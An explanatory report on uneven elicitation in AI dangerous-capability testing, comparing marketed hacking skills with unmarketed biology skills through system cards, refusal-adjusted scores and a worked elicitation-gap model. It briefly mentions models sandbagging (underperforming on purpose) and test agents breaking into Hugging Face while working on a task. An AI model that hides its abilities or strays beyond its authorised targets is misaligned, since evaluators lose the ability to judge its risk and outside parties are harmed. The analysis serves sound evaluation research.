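# Uneven elicitation of dangerous AI capabilities that developers sell and those they do not

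## What is elicitation, and what is the worry about uneven effort?

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. The results depend on both the model and elicitation, which is the effort testers put into bringing out what the model can do. Developers do a lot of elicitation for skills they can sell, especially programming, and have less reason to do it for skills with no lawful buyers. Their tests may therefore miss more of a model's ability in some dangerous fields than in others.

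OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, are a good example. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published account of its safety testing, the company's security experts set Astra to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in a web browser. Astra worked inside Codex, OpenAI's product for programmers, with web access, debugging tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. It had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack. To judge whether the same model could help a beginner with laboratory work, OpenAI relied largely on four sets of written questions, 646 in all. Outside testers have worked in a similar way. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, says an earlier OpenAI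 model scored about 54% on a set of virology questions "without the Codex harness".

There are exceptions, and many resemble work that drug companies pay for. OpenAI gives its models tools in biology tests of advanced design. In one such test, developed by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Astra had a Python environment and web search, and had to predict laboratory results for 1,100 variants of a viral shell. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), agents had to rebuild biological AI tools from the published papers, and the newer model reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance. The written questions mostly concern coaching a novice, for which there is hardly a market.

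The pattern does not always hold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a question set and two long virology tasks that the model works through as an agent. Meta's biology tests in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rely mainly on question sets, some of which also have versions that let the model use tools. The tests are also changing. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a new test in which the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms.

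### Thresholds and refusals

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Developers use it to check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which their safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the full engineering work with no human involvement. Anthropic has two similar thresholds, "CB-1" and "CB-2". A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce specialists needed for a novel weapon.

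Safeguards depend on these labels. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic screens conversations with real-time classifiers, controls who gets exemptions, and guards the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the same two ratings for the models OpenAI released in November.

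For each of the four question sets OpenAI picked an expert score as an indicative threshold for High, and compared Astra with it.

| Questions about | Number | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that rarely reaches print | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
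| Errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct because developers train their models to refuse risky questions, and a model that refuses gets no marks even if it knows the answer. On the know-how questions, Astra's raw score is well below the threshold, but its score is well above it when refusals count as correct.

A later release gives a better estimate of the true figure. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that it has the same weights as Astra, with no further training, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. On the know-how questions, Astra refused 29.2% of the time and Rosalind 9.4%. Rosalind got 78.3% right, or 85.0% if its remaining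 refusals count as correct. The lower figure is still nine more correct answers out of 60 than Astra gave. A model with these weights can therefore probably score between 78% and 85% on this test. That range is far above Astra's score, a little below OpenAI's cautious estimate for Astra, and includes the 80% line.

Testers can avoid much of this guesswork by using a helpful-only model, a version of the model with refusals removed (SecureBio calls it "railfree"). But Anthropic found that its helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the risky biology tasks. Even when a model doesn't refuse, it may not perform as well as it can.

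### Four ways to raise performance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training, in order to learn what it can do. Testers have four main ways to do this.

Prompting is the elicitation method that takes the least effort. A model asked to seat forty wedding guests may put two who aren't speaking to each other at the same table. The same model may get the plan right if it is asked to list the quarrels first and check every table against the list.

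Tools can do the parts of a task that a model does badly. A model adding up a year of household receipts unaided can make a mistake, but with access to Python it can write a few lines of code that calculate the sum exactly.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. To play a video game, for instance, a model needs software that passes it each screen and presses the buttons it chooses. The software may help more if it also keeps notes on where the player has been. How much a scaffold helps depends on the model. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with the game Pokémon FireRed even in harnesses with extra tools, while Claude Fable 5 beat it with a minimal, vision-only harness. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had guessed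 that later models might rely less on scaffolds, though they called this very uncertain.

Post-training follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how the model behaves and works on tasks. Much of it takes place in reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. For example, a program can generate thousands of Sudoku puzzles and check every finished grid, and the model gradually learns habits that lead to correct grids. Unlike a prompt, tool or scaffold, post-training changes the model itself, so it affects any later test. If one team tested the model on hacking and another spent equal hours testing it on biology, the hacking team could still have an advantage because the developer had already spent months training the model to write code.

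The gains from elicitation can be large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Barnett and Thiergart describe results from CyberSecEval 2, a hacking benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

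### Why a score is a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model couldn't do it with the prompts, tools and time the testers gave it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's limit, so a test can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but not that it has no more. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited them.

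Evaluators mostly accept that their tests may understate what a model can do. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and says that further prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could bring out more. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to remain unbeaten through 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, once in little over five hours, but AISI still described the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation techniques, notes that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model long after its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

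An evaluation result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes it an awkward basis for a safety decision. The safeguards a model needs depend on what a threat actor (a person or group who might use the model to cause harm) could do with it, and that may be more than the developer's own staff managed in the weeks before launch. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measures and the performance a relevant actor could reach with the same model.

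The word "relevant" matters in that definition because the gap depends on who is trying to elicit the capability. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats the testers as stand-ins for the attacker and compares the two sides' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outdo any lone terrorist, but not everyone who tinkers with a freely available model. Testers also have access that outsiders lack, such as helpful-only versions and the option of training a model for the dangerous task itself. Against a weak adversary, the gap could therefore be zero or negative. Barnett and Thiergart add that the testers' advantage lasts only as long as nobody steals or leaks the weights.

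Test results can also come to understate what a model can do, because elicitation techniques improve after the test is over. METR (2024), a nonprofit evaluator, suggested adding a safety margin to measured results to cover later enhancements by the developer or by outsiders.

So far, this section has covered how well a model performs the task in a test. That task may not resemble the harm it is meant to assess, which can instead make the test overestimate risk. For example, a model may answer questions about laboratory work very well and still be of little use to a beginner in the lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether biological and chemical evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk.

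### The claim in two parts

The worry about uneven elicitation combines two claims:

1. Dangerous-capability evaluations in every field may underestimate what a relevant actor could do with a model.
2. They may underestimate unmarketed capabilities by more than marketed ones.

Marketed capabilities are those that developers train for and sell, such as coding or finding software flaws. Unmarketed capabilities have little or no legitimate market, and the standard example is coaching a novice to make a pathogen. Developers also sell some biology capabilities, in products like GPT-Rosalind-6, so the distinction is not simply one between hacking and biology.

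The worry about uneven effort is that tests underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities by more in some fields than in others. This can be false even if tests underestimate them in every field. Suppose a model scores 80 on a hacking test and 50 on a biology test, and a capable attacker could get 90 and 60 out of it. A developer who added ten points to every score would be right in both fields. If the attacker could instead reach 75 in biology, the same allowance would still work for hacking but leave the biology estimate 15 points too low. The developer would be most wrong about the field in which it had practised least, and applying the same caution to every field would not correct that.

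The two claims also need different evidence. The GPT-4 Turbo case strongly supports the first but not the second, because it comes from hacking, a field in which developers sell the capability. OpenAI's reliance on written questions in biology doesn't establish the second either, since plain questions may be a good way to find out what a model knows, and a scaffold might add little. The second claim needs a comparison of how much scores rise in each field when testers put in more work.

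Low scores can have causes other than uneven effort. A model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer may also test carelessly in every field, which makes all its scores too low, including those for capabilities it sells.

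## Which dangerous capabilities do developers build for, and why?

The worry about uneven elicitation assumes that developers work harder on some dangerous capabilities than on others. The best evidence would be each company's training budget split by field, including what it spends on reinforcement-learning environments. Companies' products, prices and descriptions of how they trained each model are rougher evidence. They suggest that developers work much harder on hacking than on laboratory biology, although in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also put a good deal of work into the biology that drug companies pay for.

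### Coding and security products

Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding its code, so a model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too. Developers who improve their coding products can therefore increase a dangerous capability without intending to. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a report from the payments company Stripe, which had used the model to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day. A team working by hand would have needed more than two months. Customers like Stripe do some of a developer's elicitation. They bring real tasks, find out how to get good results, and have good reason to complain when the model falls short.

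Developers also sell hacking skill directly, to defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of security teams and makers of critical software through its Project Glasswing programme. In June it offered them an upgrade, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards on hacking lifted. Anthropic's Claude Security product now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

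OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for defensive security work, two days before its first biology model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. It later released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it specifically for authorised vulnerability research. Some of that training was meant less to improve the model's skill than to keep it within the targets a researcher has approved, after agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July while working on a task.

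OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the general model, GPT-6 Astra, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.) GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as Astra, and the GPT-6 biology model costs 50% more than Astra. But a higher price doesn't prove that OpenAI put more training into a field. The biology model is Astra with fewer refusals, and customers pay the extra 50% mainly for that, though some of it may cover the cost of vetting them.

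### Revenue

Drug companies and research institutes have become customers for biology models. Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific work with OpenAI, and people from AstraZeneca and Genmab praise Anthropic's products in its *Claude Team plan for scientists*. These companies want help for staff who already know how to work in a laboratory.

Beginners such as university students and new technicians could also be lawful customers for laboratory tutoring, though nobody could lawfully buy coaching for beginners to make a pathogen. OpenAI offers its biology models only to organisations it has approved, which must restrict them to authorised users, so it has little commercial reason to make them good at teaching people with no training.

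Developers also have a financial reason to put more effort into eliciting some capabilities than others. Getting more out of a model in programming improves a product, while getting more out of it in coaching novices to make weapons strengthens the case for safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers. Developers do have other reasons to test for dangerous capabilities thoroughly, such as fear of a catastrophe, and they bring in outside specialists like SecureBio. But they don't get customer complaints when a model is bad at helping someone make a weapon.

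Criminals have commercial motives too. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around its safeguards. Attackers may therefore put more effort into hacking than into biology, so hacking may not be the field where tests come closest to showing what models can really do.

### Ease of scoring

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a hacking exercise that a player solves by finding a hidden string. A program can check the answer in seconds, so a developer can have a model attempt a challenge thousands of times, reward the successful attempts and train on them. The quick check also lets testers change a prompt or a tool and soon see whether the score goes up.

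A cell culture takes days to grow, and somebody has to prepare it. If it fails, the instructions may have been wrong, or the person following them may have made a slip, so one attempt tells a tester little. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, makes this comparison in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. A jump in hacking capability is easy to detect, he says, whereas biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". (A wet lab is a laboratory for hands-on work with biological or chemical materials.)

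Similar differences affect what AI achieves in research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where people can check the results fairly quickly. In mathematics, agents were solving several of Paul Erdős's old problems a month. Progress in the life sciences has come more slowly and costs more to check.

Faster laboratories would reduce the cost of biological testing but not its danger. In the article, which The Irish Times republished from the Financial Times, Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, says that nobody can test biology from end to end, because that would mean letting a test subject build a bioweapon. Security testers can build an imitation company network, let the model break in, and then delete it. Biologists can substitute harmless organisms, but they then have to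 argue that success with those would carry over to dangerous ones.

Some biology is nevertheless quick to score. Scientists have already recorded the results of many experiments, and a program can compare a model's prediction with a recorded result about as fast as it can check a CTF answer. Dyno Therapeutics' tests work this way. But testing whether a model's advice works for the person who follows it is slow and expensive. Scoring is therefore a much bigger obstacle to training a model to coach novices than to training it to predict how a protein will behave.

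### Deliberate restraint

Developers sometimes hold back on purpose during training, which can leave a model less capable. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the biology model it released in June, on life-science data but not specifically on virology or the creation of biological threats, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download.

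Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 leave the model itself unchanged. Anthropic uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests in restricted fields. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. At launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, which handled most requests about biology and chemistry.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It gave two reasons for blocking more. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. It cited a viral-shell prediction test from Dyno, on which Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for it.

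The broad block on biology lost Anthropic little business. Fable's classifiers for all restricted fields together intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers would never have noticed them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that blocking almost all biology let the company offer the model to everyone else without waiting weeks or months for more precise classifiers. A similar block on programming would have lost it far more business.

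By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules from which the biology classifier learns, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable could now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a substitute, by then Opus 5, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which vetted professionals can apply for models with looser restrictions.

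Fable's classifiers also cover offensive hacking, but customers could still use the model for ordinary programming, and Anthropic's chosen defenders had been working with a Mythos-class model since April. In June, biologists were still waiting for their access programme to open, so the defenders had at least two months' head start on them in learning how to get the most out of these models.

Anthropic can run its own tests without the classifiers, so the classifiers need not lower its test scores. But they do limit what the company can learn from outsiders, because fewer biologists can find out which prompts and tools work. Would-be attackers also lose that chance to practise, so it isn't clear whether the classifiers make the elicitation gap larger or smaller.

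### Biology becomes a product

On April 16, 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑Rosalind, its first model for life-science research, initially to approved businesses in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for work such as reviewing evidence, planning experiments and analysing data. In OpenAI's comparison on LABBench2, a set of 11 research tasks, it did better than GPT-5.4 on six, and improved most at designing the materials for copying pieces of DNA. In an RNA prediction test that OpenAI ran with Dyno, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

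The same launch included a free Codex plugin that connects a model to more than 50 scientific databases, literature sources and biology tools. The plugin also works with OpenAI's general models, so users don't need access to GPT-Rosalind. Testers once had to build most of their own tools to elicit a model's biology capabilities, but now they can start with a set that OpenAI built for paying scientists. Threat actors can use the same tools, although the general models' refusals still apply.

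GPT-Rosalind left its preview phase on September 11. From October 5, its published price was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The GPT-6 version that followed at the end of October costs three times as much. OpenAI's product page, *Rosalind*, lists comparing possible drugs and troubleshooting laboratory procedures among the suggested uses. The second use is very close to what OpenAI's risk evaluations measure.

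In June, between those two releases, OpenAI updated the model to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which is its general model GPT-5.5 with some extra training. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the two models on four tests of useful research skills. LabWorkBench tests whether a model can connect a change in a real laboratory procedure with its effect on the result. MedChemBench covers the chemistry of turning molecules into drugs, GeneBench covers long analyses of genetic data, and LifeSciBench draws on tasks from working scientists. The system card adds results from the four sets of risk questions.

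| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research skills** | | | |
| LabWorkBench | 55.8% | 63.2% | +7.4 |
| LifeSciBench | 58.8% | 63.4% | +4.6 |
| MedChemBench | 25.1% | 27.5% | +2.4 |
| GeneBench | 20.4% | 21.6% | +1.2 |
| **Risk questions** | | | |
| Errors in scientists' own unpublished procedures | 44.1% | 53.3% | +9.2 |
| Know-how that rarely reaches print | 78.3% | 81.1% | +2.8 |
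| Errors in published lab procedures | 37.3% | 36.4% | −0.9 |
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 53.7% | 51.2% | −2.5 |

### What the LabWorkBench gain measures

The biggest gains in both halves of the table are on tests of practical laboratory work, which OpenAI built from material it had not found online. GPT-5.5 apparently had more room to improve there than in genetics or drug chemistry. A developer that tested only the general model would not have seen how much a modest amount of specialised training could add.

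Testers would have found a good part of the same improvement without any training if they had given the general model more computation when it answers. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much. It scored 49.6% on the scientists' unpublished procedures, 5.5 points more than GPT-5.5, while the specialised model gained 9.2 points.

The 7.4-point gain on LabWorkBench may not all reflect the elicitation gap for laboratory biology, because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on life-science data and also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. If GPT-5.5 refused any of the LabWorkBench questions, some of the gain came from fewer refusals. Refusals can affect scores a lot, as the 15-point difference between Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 on the know-how questions shows. GPT-5.5 may have refused very few LabWorkBench questions, since they come from ordinary research,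 but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

Training on life-science data can teach a model new facts as well as help it use those it already knew, so some of the gain may not come from elicitation. Whether the gain counts towards the elicitation gap also depends on the actor. Someone with only ordinary access to GPT-5.5 could not have repeated OpenAI's training, so the gain may have been out of their reach. For someone who had stolen the weights and had good biology data, the gain might be a fair estimate of the gap or even too low.

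The gain is also weak evidence about the most dangerous work. The new model scored 2.5 points lower than the old one on virology, which OpenAI left out of the specialised training. A change that small could easily be chance, but there is no sign that skill in commercial laboratory work spread to virology. Comparing biology with hacking would also require knowing how much a similar amount of extra training would have raised GPT-5.5's hacking scores.

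Results from October suggest that general progress can matter far more than specialised training. Infobae reported OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Rosalind-6 with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 under the largest reasoning budget the company tried. Only the older model had received specialised biology training on top of its general model, yet the newer one scored higher. Scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomics and from 44.0% to 61.3% on scientists' own tasks. OpenAI used different settings in June, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but these gains of 17 to 21 points are much larger than any from the specialised training on those tests.

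This weakens the worry about uneven effort. If ordinary improvements to a general model raise its biology scores this much, a field can benefit even if nobody singles it out. The protein work in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* fits that account. General GPT-6 models designed new proteins using only reasoning and code, and an internal model matched or beat specialised ones on many of the computer tests. (For the laboratory tests, specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates.)

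There are two reasons for caution. OpenAI may have included plenty of biology in Astra's general training, in which case it hardly neglected the field. The research tests listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also do not include LabWorkBench, where specialised training had helped most. General progress may improve hands-on laboratory knowledge less than it improves drug chemistry.

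### An automated laboratory

Robots can make some laboratory work much easier to score. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet. The project aimed to make a protein more cheaply by using a mixture of the working parts of cells instead of growing living cells.

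GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, and a program checked that the robots could physically make them. The robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best result cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the previous record. The amount of protein per litre also rose by 27%, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the preprint about the project.

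Part of the success seems to have come from better elicitation. During the project, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a computer for analysing data, a web browser and relevant papers. Many of the mixtures it proposed immediately afterwards beat the previous record for small volumes, and within three rounds it had set the new record for cost. By then GPT-5 also had results from earlier rounds to learn from, so the tools and papers may not explain all of the improvement. But anyone who had judged the model on its first proposals would have underestimated it.

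The project shows that a developer can give a model tens of thousands of scored attempts at a real laboratory task. The process is still much slower than a CTF challenge, since the last three rounds took two months and needed a building full of robots. OpenAI tested only one protein in one system, and people had to handle the ingredients and help improve the procedures. The robots also followed instructions exactly, which a beginner might not do. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can improve an experiment, but weak evidence that it can guide a novice through one.

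### Which capabilities have a market

Developers have built products for vulnerability discovery and drug design, which have paying customers. Expert laboratory troubleshooting also has a market, but a limited one. OpenAI trains for this skill and advertises it, but leaves virology out of the specialised training. Anthropic limits the riskier parts to people it has vetted.

It is harder to say how much of this work carries over to coaching novices. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment has much of the knowledge a tutor needs. But an expert can describe what went wrong and notice when a suggestion makes no sense, while a novice may report that everything looks fine when it doesn't. Coaching novices therefore also requires skill in choosing what to ask, which developers have little reason to train.

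Chemical weapons work has no lawful commercial market, though drug chemistry develops some related knowledge. The only possible lawful customers for nuclear weapons work are a few governments. General skills in physics, engineering and programming could still help with such work, and developers have many other reasons to improve those skills. The table sorts capabilities by whether developers can sell them, which is only a rough guide to how well a model performs.

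| Capability | Market | Why developers work on it or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery | Marketed | Defenders pay for it, coding products build the same skills, and software can check many results quickly |
| Drug design | Marketed | Drug companies pay for it, and computer tests can screen designs before slower laboratory work |
| Expert laboratory troubleshooting | Partly marketed | Scientists pay for it, but developers restrict or avoid the most dangerous areas |
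| Coaching novices towards a pathogen | Unmarketed | It has no lawful buyers, realistic tests are slow, and developers try to block it |
| Chemical weapons work | Unmarketed | It has no lawful commercial buyers, though drug chemistry builds some related skills |
| Nuclear weapons work | Unmarketed | Only a few governments could be lawful customers, though general science and programming may help |

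## When would uneven effort bias a risk assessment?

Developers work harder on their models' ability to hack than on their ability to coach novices in a laboratory, but that alone doesn't make their biology tests less reliable. Extra work would hardly change a model's biology score if the model is already close to the best it can do. The points a test misses also matter much less if no threat actor will do the extra work needed to gain them. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

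### A worked example

Suppose a model's score on a test depends on the total effort people have put into that skill. The total includes the developer's training as well as the testers' own prompts, tools and scaffolds. Call the effort e and the score C(e), and let

C(e) = 80(1 − exp(−e/10))

The score is zero with no effort. It rises quickly at first, then flattens as it approaches 80, the model's maximum. Each additional 10 units of effort closes about 63% of the remaining gap to 80.

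The developer's training amounts to 30 units of effort in hacking and 5 in biology. The testers then spend 2 units on each, which brings the totals to 32 and 7. The model scores 76.7 in hacking and 40.3 in biology.

A threat actor gets hold of the model and does the same work as the testers plus another 5 units. The actor scores 78.0 in hacking, so the elicitation gap there is 1.3 points. In biology the actor scores 55.9 and the gap is 15.6 points, about 12 times as large.

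For an actor who adds a units, the gap works out as

(80 − C(e)) × (1 − exp(−a/10))

The first part is the headroom, which is the gap between the measured score and the ceiling. The second part is the share of the headroom that the actor captures. With five units, the actor captures 39% of the headroom in either field, but only 3.3 points of headroom remain in hacking, compared with 39.7 in biology.

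Whether the gap leads to a wrong decision depends on the threshold. If the biology threshold were 50, the developer would conclude that the model was below it, even though the actor could get the model above it. If the threshold were 30 or 70, the same gap would not change the decision.

The large gap in biology also depends on the other assumptions. The table shows what happens when they change.

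| Case | Effort before the actor's addition | Actor adds | Measured score | Actor reaches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 32 | 5 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 1.3 |
| Biology | 7 | 5 | 40.3 | 55.9 | 15.6 |
| Biology, with an actor who does little | 7 | 0.5 | 40.3 | 42.2 | 1.9 |
| Biology, if general training carries over | 27 | 5 | 74.6 | 76.7 | 2.1 |
| Biology, with a low ceiling | 7 | 5 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 1.2 |

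In the carry-over case, 20 of the 30 units of hacking training also help with biology, perhaps because they teach the model to plan and check its work. In the low-ceiling case, the model knows too little biology to score above 41.5, but testers can bring out what it knows with little effort. (The formula there is 41.5(1 − exp(−e/2)).)

The measured score in the low-ceiling case is almost the same as in the original biology case, but the gap is 1.2 points instead of 15.6. Someone reading a safety report therefore can't tell from a single score whether a model is bad at biology or nobody has elicited it well. If testers had also recorded the score at half the total effort, they would have seen about 34 in the low-ceiling case and 24 in the original one.

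Real scores may not follow this curve. On some reasoning tests, they rise roughly with the logarithm of the computation a model uses, and never level off completely. If C(e) = 20 ln(1 + e), the actor's 5 units add 2.8 points in hacking and 9.7 in biology, so the gap is still more than three times as large in biology. On a task with many steps, effort may achieve almost nothing until the weakest step improves. An attacker who adds a little effort in biology might then gain very little, while one who adds much more might gain a great deal.

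### Four conditions

Uneven effort makes tests underestimate biology by much more than hacking if four things are true:

- People have put much less total effort into biology.
- The model has headroom left there.
- A relevant actor is willing and able to go well beyond what the testers did.
- Work on other fields carries over to biology only to a limited extent.

The evidence for unequal effort comes mainly from developers' products and training, but some developers have also tested hacking and weapons capabilities differently. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) covers eight developers and lists the elicitation methods each reported. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds, tools and 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only work on the prompts in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear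 weapons. Anthropic reported using tools in both fields for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and helpful-only versions in its weapons tests. OpenAI said it had applied extra training, scaffolds and prompting to GPT-5 where relevant, but did not say in which tests. The list has no elicitation methods for the other five developers. These models date from 2025, and the list records which methods a developer mentioned, not how much effort it put into them.

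Effort may also differ among the capabilities that developers do not sell. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

Headroom is harder to establish, because a low score may only mean the model is bad at the task. But small engineering faults can hide a lot of ability. When METR adapted a simple published scaffold for its 2024 experiments, performance was very poor until it added handling for very long outputs and for commands that ran too long. Programmers using a coding product would probably notice such a fault within hours, but in a scaffold that a few testers built for one biology evaluation, it might go unnoticed and be mistaken for a limit of the model.

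The gains from OpenAI's specialised training of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 suggest that there was room for improvement in ordinary laboratory work. The training left out virology, so the room for improvement there remains unknown.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation to match both "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. For hacking, both requirements call for similar elicitation, because customers and attackers both use models with tools. Coaching a novice to produce a pathogen is not an expected use of any model, so testers can base their effort only on what misuse actors could do.

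That comparison is hard to apply without an estimate of the actors' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of scaling its elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model. The reviewers gave the company 75% on this criterion and wanted to know what resources it assumed the actors had and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether the company assumes an actor who adds half a unit or one who adds five.

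On carry-over, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, says researchers don't yet understand how different capabilities relate to one another. The best sign of strong carry-over is that GPT-Rosalind-6 beat its specialised predecessor on research tests without any specialised training. If general training improves hands-on laboratory advice as much, the example's 27 units may be closer to the truth than its 7.

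Skills can also fail to carry over fully between very similar tasks. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, describes a fault in newer Claude models when they work in Pi, an independent coding scaffold. The edit itself is usually right, but the models add made-up fields to the request, so Pi rejects it and they have to try again. Older Claude models don't do this. One theory is that Anthropic trained the newer ones heavily on the editing tools in its own product, Claude Code. The underlying skill did carry over, and an engineer could probably work around the fault, but only after somebody noticed it. Models could have similar faults in a biology scaffold with unfamiliar tools.

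### A debate about hidden ability

In 2025, Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, started an online debate with a post called *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. An overhang here means abilities that models already have but that nobody has elicited. Alfour argued that the overhang was growing unnoticed because companies moved on to the next model before they understood the last one. Tests might therefore not reveal that a model had crossed a danger threshold until long after it did. In the comments, Alfour added that trusting today's tests means assuming that today's evaluators are better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years.

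One commenter replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had drawn out much of the easily reached ability, at least on the kinds of task that developers train on. Messier tasks with no automatic scoring might still be under-elicited, but evaluators could use scores on the trained tasks as a rough upper bound, assuming that with better elicitation the model could do as well on the messy tasks as on the trained ones.

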